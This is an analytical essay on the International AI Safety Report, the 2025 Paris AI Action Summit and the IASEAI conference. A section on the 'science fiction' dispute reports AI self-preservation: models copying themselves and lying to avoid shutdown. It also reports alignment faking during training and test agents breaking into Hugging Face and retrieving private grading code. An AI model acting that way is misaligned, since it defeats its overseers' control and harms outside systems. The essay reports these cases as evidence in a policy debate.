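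The interim report also gave little detail on the advantages and disadvantages of open models, although few questions had divided researchers more sharply before Bletchley. Several of the people best qualified to set out the arguments were among its writers and advisers.

Research on AI moves too fast for journals, so the writers could cite work that had not been peer reviewed. They instead required such things as a clear account of the methods and their limitations, and influence among scientists. They also put an asterisk next to sources from AI companies. Requiring influence is sensible for established work, but it is a harder condition for new findings and little-known researchers to meet.

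Some of the report's conclusions soon became outdated. In May 2024 the experts found no substantial evidence that general-purpose AI could automate sophisticated cybersecurity tasks. By the summer of 2026, the British institute that had hosted the secretariat was testing how well even freely downloadable models could attack a company network. The 2024 finding may have been correct at the time, but a government that relied on it for long would have been badly prepared. An IPCC-style process lasting five to seven years would have made this problem far worse. The best remedy is to repeat the assessment often, as the January 2025 edition began to do.

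The deadline also had advantages. It gave busy academics a reason to finish and meant ministers received the evidence just before they discussed it at the Seoul summit. A slower report might have been better, but it would have arrived too late for that discussion.

### Who and what was missing

Pouget and colleagues called the interim report the most significant step so far towards a global understanding of the risks from advanced AI. But they objected that the participating countries were mostly high-income and that Britain had set the procedures by itself. They also criticised the focus on general-purpose AI for excluding facial recognition and online recommendation algorithms, both of which already had large effects on society, and the focus on risks for neglecting the benefits, which many countries care about at least as much.

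Bengio answered some of this in advance. He was confident that it had been right to limit the interim version to general-purpose AI, and he expected the contributors to choose the main improvements for the next edition together. The writers responded to the charge of exclusivity by noting that the panel had members from all the UN's regional groups. It included nominees from Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Indonesia and the Philippines, but more than 150 countries were still unrepresented. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes the procedures as agreed by the chair and the panel, which answers the complaint about Britain for the full edition.

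In *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration*, Chatham House (2024) praised the report for admitting uncertainty and for not imposing a single definition of AI safety. It called for including more disciplines, such as climate science, and more countries from the Global Majority, a term for the countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East. It also warned that politics can enter scientific meetings, since some researchers have political biases and governments can use "independent" experts for their own purposes. The report's panel was open to this because it included serving officials, although they could only advise and object, not overrule the chair.

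Bengio had kept out contributions from company representatives to avoid conflicts of interest. But this did not apply to the governments' nominees, and Japan had chosen Hiroaki Kitano, the chief technology officer of Sony. Pouget and colleagues worried that the experts knew too little about what companies were doing. Much of the latest evidence on AI's abilities and use is private, and the process had no way to take in confidential data. They suggested that trusted intermediaries could collect the data from companies and remove sensitive details before publication.

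After the interim version came out, Bengio invited companies and civil society groups to submit evidence for the full edition. Only a few outside organisations had commented on the first draft, and the five that the secretariat thanked by name were all based in Britain. In the UK government's *Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight*, Bronwyn Fox, the Australian panel member, looked forward to including the voices of First Nations peoples in later reports. Yi Zeng, the Chinese panel member, was pleased that the writers had adopted his major suggestions, which is some evidence that panel members could influence the text as well as approve of it.

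The last doubt was about Britain's role as host. In its *Fourth progress report*, the AI Safety Institute listed the scientific report among its own "products", an awkward description for an independent international assessment. Pouget and colleagues wanted a different organisation to host the report permanently but found no ideal candidate. The network of AI safety institutes was a small group of friendly countries, and it was unclear whether China could join. The OECD had experience with annual reports, but its 38 members were mostly wealthy countries. The International Science Council, which brings together scientific bodies from around the world, had fewer political ties but often depended on funding for single projects.

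They recommended keeping the British arrangement until something better was ready, and governments kept it. They also wanted a separate UN assessment that involved member states more closely, and suggested that the two might share some advisers or staff without becoming too dependent on each other. Bengio chaired the 2026 edition of the safety report and the United Nations lists him as co-chair of its scientific panel on AI, which is a closer link than they suggested.

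## The first full International AI Safety Report at the Paris summit

The UK government published the full International AI Safety Report on 29 January 2025, twelve days before the Paris summit opened. Officials had three times as long to read it as they had for the interim version, which Yoshua Bengio delivered four days before the Seoul summit, but they made less use of it. Ministers in Seoul held a session on the interim report and noted it in their statement. The Paris statement did not mention the full report, and its only confirmed place on the official programme was at a science conference three days before the main summit.

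### What the 96 experts found

Ninety-six experts contributed, up from 75 for the interim version. The UK government's *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit* rounded the number to 100. The OECD joined the thirty countries, the EU and the UN in nominating a member of the advisory panel. There were also many more outside reviewers. The secretariat had thanked five British organisations by name in the interim version. In the full report it thanked 19 civil society bodies and 14 companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Zhipu but not OpenAI. One of the reviewers was the Mozilla Foundation, whose openness statement had opposed tight control of AI before Bletchley.

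The report's three parts cover what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it brings, and which techniques can reduce them. A few years earlier, the best language models could rarely produce a coherent paragraph. By the end of 2024 they could write programs and, according to Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025), match experts with doctorates on tests in biology, chemistry and physics. Many companies were investing in AI agents, which plan and act towards a goal with little or no human oversight. The experts expected capable agents to complete longer projects than existing systems could, which would bring more benefits and more risks.

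The full report keeps the interim report's three groups of risks (malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks) but spreads its coverage more widely. Loss of control takes up about ten pages, harm to the environment about eleven and the labour market about nine. There are also chapters on market concentration and on the "AI divide" between countries, which Bengio had not had time to cover in the interim version. Jobs, the environment, market concentration and the AI divide were also among the French government's main subjects for Paris. A host could have used the report for a session on energy or inequality without mentioning catastrophe.

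The experts were more cautious about remedies. They saw promising research but wanted urgent work on how fast AI would advance, how models work internally and how to design them to behave reliably. According to a summary of the UK government's publication, they also described a dilemma for governments. Officials who act early may choose measures that prove useless or unnecessary. If they wait for clear evidence, society may be unprepared, and it may be too late to reduce the risk at all. The experts did not say which mistake was worse, because their terms of reference ruled out policy recommendations.

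### The note on o3

Work on the report ended on 5 December 2024. OpenAI then shared early test results from its new model, o3, and Bengio added a two-page note warning that the text was already out of date.

On some of the hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and science, o3 did far better than any earlier model. The best score on a set of real software problems had risen from 2% at the start of 2024 to 49% in October, and o3 reached 71.7% in December. It beat many, but not all, human experts on some tests. Bengio wrote that it also did well on an abstract reasoning test that many experts, "including myself", had until recently thought was out of reach.

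Part of the improvement came from inference scaling, which means giving a model more computing power while it works on a problem. This makes each answer more expensive, but R1, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek had just released, showed that researchers were bringing the cost down. Bengio concluded that progress might stay fast or even accelerate, and he asked readers to bear this in mind when they read the risk assessments. He also admitted that nobody outside OpenAI yet knew how o3 would perform on open-ended real-world tasks.

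The interim report had left open whether progress would slow or continue, and suggested watching whether reasoning kept improving. Strong evidence that reasoning was still improving arrived in the eight weeks between the end of writing and publication. The note strengthened Bengio's case that governments needed regular assessments, and gave ministers in Paris something new to discuss.

### Where Bengio presented the report

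In 2024, Bengio wrote in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* that the final version "will be presented at the AI Action Summit". Whether it was presented there depends on what counts as the summit.

Bengio first presented the report on Thursday 6 February at the École normale supérieure, a university in Paris, according to The Standard's *International report warns against loss of control over AI* (2025). He went beyond its text, according to the same news story in Hürriyet Daily News, *International report warns against loss of control over AI*. He called for heavier international regulation and said he was most scared by the possibility that humanity could disappear within ten years. Both newspapers' headlines attributed the warning to the report, although the fears they quoted were Bengio's own. The report was barred from making recommendations, but Bengio,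 as its chair, was still free to campaign. This gave any government that disliked his opinions an easy excuse to treat the report's evidence as part of his campaign.

The next day Bengio spoke at the Science Days, the summit's official scientific programme, on the campus of the Institut Polytechnique de Paris. IP Paris' *Program* lists an hour for the session in the Poincaré amphitheatre, where two French ministers also addressed the conference. Bengio gave a keynote, then joined a discussion with Dawn Song, one of the report's senior advisers, and three members of its advisory panel: Yi Zeng from China, Nuria Oliver from Spain and Guillaume Avrin, the French government's national coordinator for AI. According to the Council of the EU, member states had already finished approving the summit statement at 19:09 the evening before.

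There is less evidence about the two days in the Grand Palais, the exhibition hall where leaders met on 10 and 11 February. The French government's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* describes a first day of talks and round tables, mostly about what AI can offer, and a second day for heads of state. It does not name the report. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who writes on AI risk, complained in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, that discussion of the report was "relegated to a back room". Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* also mentioned a back room and called the discussion a side event. Neither gives a time, a speaker or the size of the audience. The report was probably discussed at a side session and not on the main programme.

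The UK government later wrote that Bengio's team had presented the report "at the AI Action Summit in Paris". This is true if the summit includes the Science Days, as it does in the French press kit, which counts the whole week from 6 to 11 February. But the wording could mislead readers into thinking that ministers discussed the findings, as they had in Seoul.

The French government had promised that the summit would "take stock" of AI developers' voluntary commitments. But according to RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, the programme included no follow-up from the companies that had promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks before Paris. Ó hÉigeartaigh recalled that organisations hurriedly arranged their own presentations of the frameworks in hotels around the city.

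A former Chinese ambassador to Britain responded to the report's length by suggesting "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"), according to *AI Action Summit report*, a review from the UN's AI for Good programme. The review also found Bengio's work "somewhat out of kilter" with a summit that looked to "tools not rules". The contrast is odd because a third of Bengio's report was about technical tools and it recommended no rules.

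### The leaked draft and the signed statement

The draft statement that Transformer obtained is dated 30 January, one day after the report came out. It does not mention the report, although French officials already knew what was in it. Avrin sat on the panel that had reviewed the report, and Clara Chappaz, France's minister for AI, had co-signed one of its forewords. The Council of the EU circulated a slightly different version of the statement on 7 February, and Digital Watch published the final text with its signatories.

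| Subject | Leaked draft, 30 January | Copy for EU members, 7 February | Signed text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier summits | Praise for Bletchley and Seoul; governments "note" the voluntary commitments | Same | Same |
| Risk named in the safety paragraph | Harm to "information integrity" | Same | Same |
| International AI Safety Report | No mention | No mention | No mention |
| Planned UN scientific panel on AI | Renewed commitment to start it | Same | Same |
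| Other work on AI governance | Governments take note of it | Governments have "worked towards a mapping" of it | Governments take note of it |
| Military AI | No exclusion | Excluded | Excluded |

Transformer called the final statement identical to the leak, which is nearly right. Governments filled in the number of countries taking part, named the nine founders of a platform for public interest AI, and added a few notes. The wording of the safety paragraph did not change. Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, said on the first day of the summit that Britain was still "in negotiations", according to City AM's *UK and US refuse to sign AI summit agreement*, but those talks barely changed the text.

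At Bletchley, governments had warned of catastrophic harm, and in Seoul ministers had described AI that could evade human oversight or help someone build a biological weapon. The Paris text mentions none of these dangers. It presents safety mainly as a way to help people trust AI and so benefit from it.

Governments named science as one of three principles for their actions, along with solutions and standards, and recommitted to the UN panel, which did not yet exist. It is strange that they promised a future scientific assessment but ignored Bengio's report, which thirty of them had just sponsored. One possible reason is the complaint in the press kit that only seven countries took part in all the main international AI initiatives and 119 took part in none. A UN body would be open to all countries, while Britain ran the secretariat of Bengio's report. But this explains a preference for the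 UN better than it explains complete silence about the report, since the governments could have welcomed both in a single clause.

### Who refused to sign

Digital Watch lists 57 countries as signatories, counting Estonia once although it appears twice. Press reports gave totals of 60 or 61. China signed, although it had signed neither of the government texts in Seoul. Some organisations that are not governments, including Hugging Face, also signed.

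Six of the thirty countries that nominated experts to Bengio's panel are missing from the summit declaration's signatories: the United States, Britain, Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye. The United States and Britain attracted nearly all the attention. American officials disliked the phrase "inclusive and sustainable" and had pressed to remove it, according to the news report *UK and US snub France by refusing to sign AI summit declaration*. The British prime minister's spokesman objected that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal properly with national security.

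Herbie Bradley, formerly of the UK AI Safety Institute, had partly predicted this after reading the leaked draft. He told Transformer that signing would not be in the new American administration's interests and that, if it refused, Britain should "strongly consider" refusing too. Many people therefore suspected that Britain was following Washington. The spokesman denied knowing the American reasons. Britain signed a separate agreement on sustainability at the same summit, so it did not share the American dislike of the word "sustainable". Its complaint about security also fits the text, which says almost nothing on the subject. Still, the draft's paragraph on safety had been just as thin, and British officials waited until the last day to reject the text. The security objection was probably both sincere and convenient.

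### The case for a broader summit

The French government had a reasonable argument for changing the summit's subject. Officials pointed to problems that AI was already causing or would soon cause. For example, they expected the industry's energy needs to be ten times higher in 2026 than in 2023, and they worried that a few private companies controlled the technology. The press kit listed five themes, from jobs and culture to trustworthy AI and global AI governance. More than 700 people worked on them in groups that met from the summer of 2024.

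In the hosts' view, Bletchley had started building a "solid scientific consensus", and it was now time to develop tools and common standards. This treats the scientific stage as finished. Bengio's International AI Safety Report stated that its authors still disagreed on major questions, and the o3 results had just shown how quickly the facts could change.

Anne Bouverot, President Macron's envoy for the summit, accepted some concerns about safety. She told the French Tech Journal in an interview, *Global AI Summit Aims to Bridge Digital Divide and Promote 'AI Biodiversity'*, that "we need to do everything we can to mitigate the risks". Her opening speech in the Grand Palais covered AI's effects on the environment, according to Milmo's *‘Engine of inequality’* (2025).

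*The Paris AI Summit*, by Tasioulas, Cofone and Green of Oxford, welcomed the move away from "AI safety" rhetoric about existential threats, though it too called the summit a missed opportunity. An analysis on the trade website eTrade for all judged the summit a success because it rebalanced the debate about AI's risks.

The summit's broader agenda is easier to defend than its results. David Leslie, who directs ethics research at the Alan Turing Institute, told Davies, in *'Devoid of any meaning'*, that the statement did not adequately address real-world harms such as bias, weak cybersecurity and threats to privacy. He also thought the summit could have said more about fair access to computing for poorer countries. The broader agenda was meant to cover these subjects, which extreme risks had supposedly crowded out. The hosts did produce an observatory for AI's energy use, which several critics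 praised, and the Current AI foundation. On jobs, governments mostly agreed to study the problem through another network of observatories.

### What the scientists said afterwards

According to Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit*, Bengio wrote on X that science showed major risks arising soon enough that leaders needed to take them much more seriously, and that "the summit missed this opportunity". He was speaking for himself, and his first claim went further than his report, whose contributors disagreed about timing.

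Stuart Russell was harsher, calling the failure to address catastrophic risks in the leaked draft "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude". Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, described the statement as a step backwards and claimed that its weakness "led countries not to sign". That may be partly true of Britain, but it is wrong about the United States, which a stronger text would have driven further away. Vice-President JD Vance told the leaders that he had not come to talk about AI safety, and he attacked excessive regulation.

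Other scientists disagreed with all three. Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist, called Vance's speech the "most forceful" she had heard from a leader on the opportunities of AI. Kowatek's *AI pioneer Fei-Fei Li says AI policy must be based on science* reported that before the summit she had asked for policy based on "science, not science fiction". Officials who wanted to talk about opportunities could therefore also quote a famous scientist, and the report that might have helped them weigh the scientists' conflicting opinions was not under discussion.

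Ó hÉigeartaigh admitted that he and many colleagues had underestimated how fast politics was moving. They had assumed that a new host would respect the process begun at Bletchley even if its priorities changed. He advised against trying to bring extreme risks back into the next summit. He thought a small forum limited to the security of the most advanced models would work better, partly because it would threaten American policy less than broad regulation.

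### Why the report lost its place

People have offered three explanations: France's own priorities, American demands about the wording, and a wider political shift after the US election and the release of DeepSeek's cheap model.

The dates suggest that the summit's wider agenda came from France. In July 2024, Hadrien Pouget had already described the summit as a chance to change the story about AI, in *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI*. Two days later Bouverot called for "concrete action" in Axios' *It's time for "concrete action," says Macron's AI expert* (2024). That was more than three months before Donald Trump won the election and six months before DeepSeek released R1. France also had commercial reasons, because it wanted investment and customers for companies such as Mistral. Tech Policy Press' *From safety to action* described the wider agenda as part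 of a deliberate effort to assert France's position in the world. During the summit Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI and advertised the country's nuclear electricity with the slogan "plug, baby, plug".

The evidence for American demands is weaker. According to Ó hÉigeartaigh, The Times reported on the first day that the United States had insisted that the text not mention existential risk, the environmental effects of AI or the United Nations. If so, France conceded at most one of the three points, since the signed text refers to the UN several times and has a passage on energy and the environment. Existential risk was already missing from the draft of 30 January, ten days after Trump took office. The Americans could have asked for its removal in those ten days, but Bouverot did not want to include it anyway.

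Political changes shaped the summit's atmosphere more than its agenda did. Scott (2025), in *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety*, pointed to new leaders in Washington and Brussels and called competition the "North Star" for lawmakers. Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris highlights a shifting policy landscape* added the movement for open-source AI and DeepSeek's success, which increased the focus on rivalry between countries. Bengio said that DeepSeek had "sped up the race, which isn't good for safety". OpenAI executives told Axios that government leaders in private meetings were more interested in getting data centres built than in safety.

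The election did remove one obstacle to the French plan. Pouget noted that Britain had set the tone at Bletchley with strong American support. An American government that still cared about this agenda might have pressed France to give the report a session or to finish the work on risk thresholds. After January 2025, the only other obvious country likely to press France was Britain, which supplied the report's secretariat. Within days of the summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

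### The "science fiction" dispute

Before the summit, Bouverot said that the time of Bletchley had been "a bit of a science fiction moment", and that there was no evidence "today" of the risk that AI could escape human control. Critics often quote her as dismissing catastrophic risk as "science fiction", but her own words were a little more careful. In an article three days after the summit, Bouverot (2025) listed "a loss of control" among the concerns that AI raises.

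Her claim was partly right. The interim report had recorded broad agreement among its experts that existing AI could not yet cause a loss of control, and none had happened by February 2025. But researchers had begun to see some of the behaviour that could lead to one. In December 2024 Apollo Research, which tests AI models, put several in a fictional scenario where they faced shutdown. Some, including OpenAI's o1 and a version of Anthropic's Claude, tried to copy themselves to another server, and some lied about it when questioned. In the same month Anthropic and the non-profit Redwood Research showed that a version of Claude would strategically mislead its developers during training.

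These were staged experiments, and the attempts to escape failed. A sceptic could say that the models were acting out a story that researchers had written. Li made a related point when she said that chatbots have no "intentions, free will or consciousness". She may well be right about consciousness, but the argument for loss of control does not depend on it, because a system that copies itself to avoid shutdown is a problem for its operators whether or not it feels anything.

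Another kind of sceptic distrusts the people who talk about existential risk. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* contrasts AI executives with the tobacco companies, which fought regulation by asking for more research. It is fair to look for self-interest, but the Paris summit does not fit this argument well. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told the summit that "the biggest risk could be missing out", and Mensch of Mistral wanted Europe to adopt AI faster. Dario Amodei of Anthropic was the exception among the prominent company heads, calling the summit a missed opportunity.

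A real incident now provides better evidence than the staged experiments. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI said five agents also ran commands on its own research computers and retrieved private grading code.

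These agents broke into real computers, and nobody had written them a story about escaping, so such behaviour is not confined to contrived experiments. There is now evidence of AI systems getting round the limits their developers set, though it does not show that AI will cause a catastrophe. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how OpenAI would score the test, and the company was able to extend its monitoring afterwards, so people had not lost control in the sense that the interim report defined.

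The dilemma described in the 2025 report explains the dispute better than either side's slogans do. Bouverot treated the lack of evidence as a reason to leave loss of control off the agenda. But governments use summits to decide what to prepare for, and seventeen months is not long to prepare. She was right that present harms also needed attention, and some of the scientists now advising governments agree with her. UN News (2026) interviewed two members of the UN's scientific panel, which has since started work. Bengio spoke of "growing evidence of deceptive AI behaviour", while the journalist Maria Ressa was more worried about AI spreading lies faster, which she called an "information Armageddon".

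### Readers outside the summit

The British government translated the executive summary into Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish, the official languages of the UN besides English. University researchers used the report for teaching. At Victoria University of Wellington, Knott presented it to an audience in 41 slides (*A summary of what's in the 2025 International AI Safety Report*). On an early slide, Knott noted that governments had meant the report to inform the discussion in Paris and added, "As we saw, that didn't happen!" Mason-Williams, Kirch and Sage gave a reading group a series of talks on the report's three parts (*Reflections on The International AI Safety Report*).

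These are small audiences for a document that thirty governments had sponsored, but the report's survival did not depend on the summit. Britain had already promised to provide the secretariat until the report found a permanent home, and Bengio had agreed to stay as chair for 2025. Chappaz had said at the launch that the work "must be perpetuated in the long term". Her government gave it little help in Paris, but the second edition still came out on 3 February 2026, in time for the next summit in New Delhi, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

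## The safety and ethics conference at the OECD and its successor

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) held its first conference at the OECD's headquarters in Paris on 6 and 7 February 2025, a few days before the summit that gave little attention to Bengio's report. The association wanted to bring together two groups of researchers who had mostly published separately before Bletchley: those who feared that people would lose control of AI, and those who studied harms that AI was already doing, such as biased decisions, false information and the growing power of a few companies.

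The association dates from 2024, and Stuart Russell is its president. Volunteers run it and it takes no gifts from companies, according to Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026), a summary of one of the association's webinars. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *The path to safe, ethical AI* quotes the association's mission, which is to "ensure that AI systems are guaranteed to operate safely and ethically". This is a demanding standard, because nine months before the conference the interim scientific report had found that no existing technique could give a quantitative guarantee of safety. Russell had advised on that report, yet just before the conference he told AFP that AI must come with "cast-iron guarantees" against mass harm, as The Standard reported.

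### Who could attend

Attendance was free but by invitation. Applicants submitted a statement of interest or proposed a talk or poster, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI*. Anyone could watch the OECD's livestream. The programme had more than 40 talks, and the speakers included three Nobel laureates: Geoffrey Hinton, the economist Joseph Stiglitz and the journalist Maria Ressa.

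The OECD also listed its Secretary-General, Mathias Cormann, as a speaker. He was due at a round table on trust at the summit on 10 February and at the session with heads of state the next day, so at least one speaker could take the scientists' message to the summit in the Grand Palais. But the conference was held at the OECD, so he may have been included as a courtesy. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN Secretary-General's envoy on technology, spoke about international efforts to govern AI, according to ICT4Peace.

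The French minister Clara Chappaz was also due in the same building on the conference's second day, to help launch a framework for companies to report how they follow the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct. The launch was a separate event, so her presence in the building is not evidence that she heard any of the scientists.

The association's conference clashed with the summit's official science conference, on a campus outside Paris. Bengio managed to address both.

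### From extinction to market power

Hinton gave his keynote, "What Is Understanding?", remotely. He wanted researchers to agree on whether AI understands things the way people do, because anyone who gets this wrong will misjudge what AI can do. He compared the dispute to the one over climate change before scientists reached a consensus. In his view, a language model doesn't store sentences but treats words as "flexible Lego blocks" that change shape to fit their neighbours. To critics who dismiss this as autocomplete, he replied that human memory works the same way, since people rebuild their memories and often get details wrong while keeping the overall meaning.

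Hinton concluded that AI would surpass us, which he called "very scary", because people pass on knowledge in small pieces while AI systems can synchronise trillions of bits almost at once. This part of his argument does not depend on the comparison with memory. A sceptic could deny that models understand anything and still worry about machines that can learn a skill once and share it with every copy.

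Stiglitz thought the main problems were social and political. Knott's *What happened at the Paris AI Summit* summarises Stiglitz's argument that companies' interests differ from society's, with American healthcare as the example. Stiglitz expected AI to increase inequality, especially between countries, and feared that one company would dominate if progress was fast. He called trillion-dollar companies "testimony to regulatory failure". He wanted new rules on competition, tax and intellectual property, but did not expect them to work perfectly. SCTY's *AI at a Crossroads* (2025), a participant's report, quotes him as saying "getting alignment is essentially impossible".

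Safety researchers use "alignment" to mean making an AI's goals match what people want, and Stiglitz applied the word to companies. The comparison is a good one because a company rewarded for profit can go wrong in the same way as an AI trained on a poor reward, by pursuing what its owners measure at the expense of what society needs. An AI developer with this problem could solve the technical side of alignment and still build an AI that serves the wrong interests.

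Ressa, who founded the Philippine news site Rappler, said that the online information system "rewards lying" and that democracies were electing autocrats as a result. She put much of the blame on the algorithms that choose what people see, and told the AI researchers in the audience that they were partly responsible. Phil Chetwynd of the news agency AFP called the emergency "existential". Safety researchers normally use that word for human extinction or something close to it, but Chetwynd meant the loss of a shared set of facts, so the two groups sounded closer than they were.

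Max Tegmark wanted a ban on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or betters humans in every field. He argued that people do not need AGI to get most of what they want from AI, and that "tool AI", which helps people with particular tasks, could improve healthcare without taking over. He proposed that developers should have to prove their systems safe before release, as drug companies do. He also described a race to AGI between China and the United States as a "suicide race" that both had selfish reasons to call off. That conclusion follows only if each government believes that nobody can control AGI, because a government that expects to control its own has a selfish reason to keep racing.

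The two groups came closest to agreeing on AI agents. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, told the conference that "fully autonomous AI agents should not be developed". Bengio, who came to the subject fearing catastrophe, also preferred tightly constrained tools. Forrester's *Lessons From The Inaugural Conference Of The International Association* reported an overwhelming consensus among Hinton, Mitchell, Bengio and Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind that nobody should pursue AGI without knowing how to control it. Google DeepMind was trying to build AGI at the time, so the agreement evidently allowed different views on how to proceed. Mitchell's warning seems more justified since July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

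Kate Crawford, who studies AI's effects on society and the environment, talked about the Jevons paradox, in which a more efficient technology leads people to use more of a resource, as wider roads can bring more traffic. Cheap models such as DeepSeek's might therefore increase AI's total energy use. She wanted regulators to require companies to fully disclose their energy sources and emissions, and suggested the EU could treat climate damage as one of the risks its AI Act covers.

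### Choosing values by vote

Another session covered how to choose the values an AI should follow when people disagree, a question neither group can answer alone. Evi Micha, a computer scientist, examined reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method for training chatbots. Developers show people pairs of answers and ask which is better. From these choices, developers work out a score, called a reward, for any answer the model might give, then train the model to produce answers with high scores.

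To get the scores, developers often use the Bradley-Terry-Luce model. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), it assumes that

probability that a person prefers A to B = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

An answer that scores one point higher than its rival should win about 73% of comparisons. The developer adjusts the scores until the predictions fit people's choices as well as possible.

The formula assumes that each answer has one true score and treats disagreement as random error. But people may disagree because they have different values. In that case the training amounts to an election, and the formula is a voting rule that nobody chose for its fairness. Social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, has tests for voting rules. One of the simplest is that if every voter prefers A to B, the group must not rank B above A.

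Micha showed that the Bradley-Terry-Luce model fails some of the field's basic tests, and she proposed new rules under the name "linear social choice". "Linear" means that an answer's score is a weighted sum of its features, such as length or politeness, so people in effect vote on the weights.

Better voting rules don't settle who gets to vote. A poster about CIVICS, a dataset for examining the values in language models, raised the question of whose values should count when even human rights frameworks differ between cultures. Most speakers in the social choice session were American academics, and Knott found it ironic that they were refining democratic methods while their own democracy was in such trouble.

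### A call to action issued a day late

On the final day, the association issued a ten-point call to action based on the conference's research and discussions. The Schwartz Reisman Institute and SCTY say it was addressed to lawmakers, academics and the public, while Center for AI Policy's *IASEAI '25* (2025) lists policymakers, researchers and industry leaders. Most of the points in the table below require government action.

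| What the call asked for | Who would have to act | Nearest response at the Paris summit |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition of how significant new AI developments are | Everyone addressed | General words about rapid change, with nothing on extreme risks |
| Prevention of AI-driven disruption to institutions and society | Mainly lawmakers | Observatories to study jobs, and a mention of "information integrity" |
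| More publicly funded research | Lawmakers | Public money for Current AI, mostly for datasets and open tools |
| Global cooperation | Governments | A renewed promise of a UN scientific panel, but no American or British signature |
| Binding safety standards | Lawmakers | None |

The first request came closest to being met in writing, since governments wrote in the Paris statement that AI's rapid development "represents a major paradigm shift". But EU member states had finished approving the text the evening before the association published its call, so the call did not cause any of the matches in the table.

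Most of the money announced in Paris was for building AI, and little was for the research that the association wanted. Macron announced private investment in France, and according to RUSI, the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, announced a €200 billion fund for European AI.

Binding standards had no chance, because France wanted support for global governance without binding rules, as The News International (2025) reported on the eve of the summit. Anne Bouverot said that the organisers did not want to spend their time "talking only about the risks". Gillian Hadfield, a speaker at the conference who co-wrote the consensus paper, had also given a reason for delay when she told a panel that nobody yet knew which limits and standards to set. She wanted governments to build the legal machinery immediately, so that they could act once they did know. This request is more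 practical than asking for a standard that regulators do not yet know how to write, and a host with France's priorities could have accepted it more easily.

### A room of allies

The Center for AI Policy, which wanted stronger regulation, complained that the conference had "primarily convened those already committed to AI safety". Its representative thought safety researchers also needed to argue with people worried about the economy, national security or America's lead over China. Vice-President Vance raised those concerns with the leaders a few days later, when most of the scientists were not there to respond.

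The admission process probably made this worse, since few people who reject the whole idea of AI safety would apply. The clash of dates probably did too. Knott thought the official science conference had more speakers who opposed regulation, so the two sides could attend separate events on the same two days. Forrester, a firm that advises businesses, noticed that the companies that buy AI were also missing, and argued that these customers have the most power to demand safe products. Forrester has an interest in saying so, but a large customer can refuse to buy an unsafe system without waiting for a new law.

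Participants still disagreed about a good deal. Some speakers thought that nobody could remove bias from AI and that society would have to live with it. Derek Leben of Carnegie Mellon University was more hopeful and proposed combining several fairness measures in an order of priority inspired by the philosopher John Rawls. On the closing panel, the philosopher Toby Ord argued that even unlikely catastrophes deserve serious attention. Zico Kolter, who heads Carnegie Mellon's machine learning department, objected to simple comparisons between AI and purely destructive technologies.

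Attendees also had different impressions of the conference. Forrester's analyst heard "existential urgency" throughout. In an interview with Stanford HAI, Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford praised the conference for its serious work on present-day harms, "moving beyond hypothetical risks". The association may have given both groups what they came for, or they may have mostly gone to different sessions, since the programme had separate tracks for subjects such as interpretability and manipulation.

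A joint declaration by The Elders, a group of former political leaders, is some firmer evidence of cooperation. It called on governments to manage AI for the public good. Bengio and Russell signed it, and so did Crawford, Ressa and Alondra Nelson, who had signed Mozilla's openness statement in 2023.

The best reply to the criticism that such meetings only reach people who already agree is that a profession needs a place to set its own standards. Doctors do not invite tobacco companies to help write their code of ethics. In the January 2026 webinar, Russell and his colleagues discussed a binding principle for members on lethal autonomous weapons, modelled on the American Medical Association's rule against taking part in executions. The subject was topical because, just before the 2025 conference, Google had backed away from its promise not to work on AI weapons. But unlike doctors, who need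 a licence to practise, engineers can build weapons software without belonging to any association. A rule for members would therefore mostly bind people who already agreed with it, at least until employers or universities began to care about membership.

The association also made more specific demands of governments at the webinar. It wanted people to have a right to know whether they are talking to a machine, protection for private conversations with AI, and rules to stop chatbots from making children emotionally dependent. Developers would have to prove before release that their systems will not cross certain red lines, such as copying themselves or giving advice on biological weapons. Russell, who helped convene the Beijing dialogue that set similar red lines in 2024, suggested requiring stronger proof for more serious harms. Society might tolerate an AI that impersonates a human once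 a month, but he wanted the risk of human extinction kept to perhaps one in 100 million a year.

Companies say they do not know how to meet any numerical limit on risk. Russell answered that nobody would accept this from a nuclear power station. He is right about nuclear power, but nobody understands large language models well enough to calculate their risk, so no developer could prove compliance and the rule would amount to a ban on the most capable models. Russell seems willing to accept this, since he suggested that training "a giant black box" may be the wrong way to build AI.

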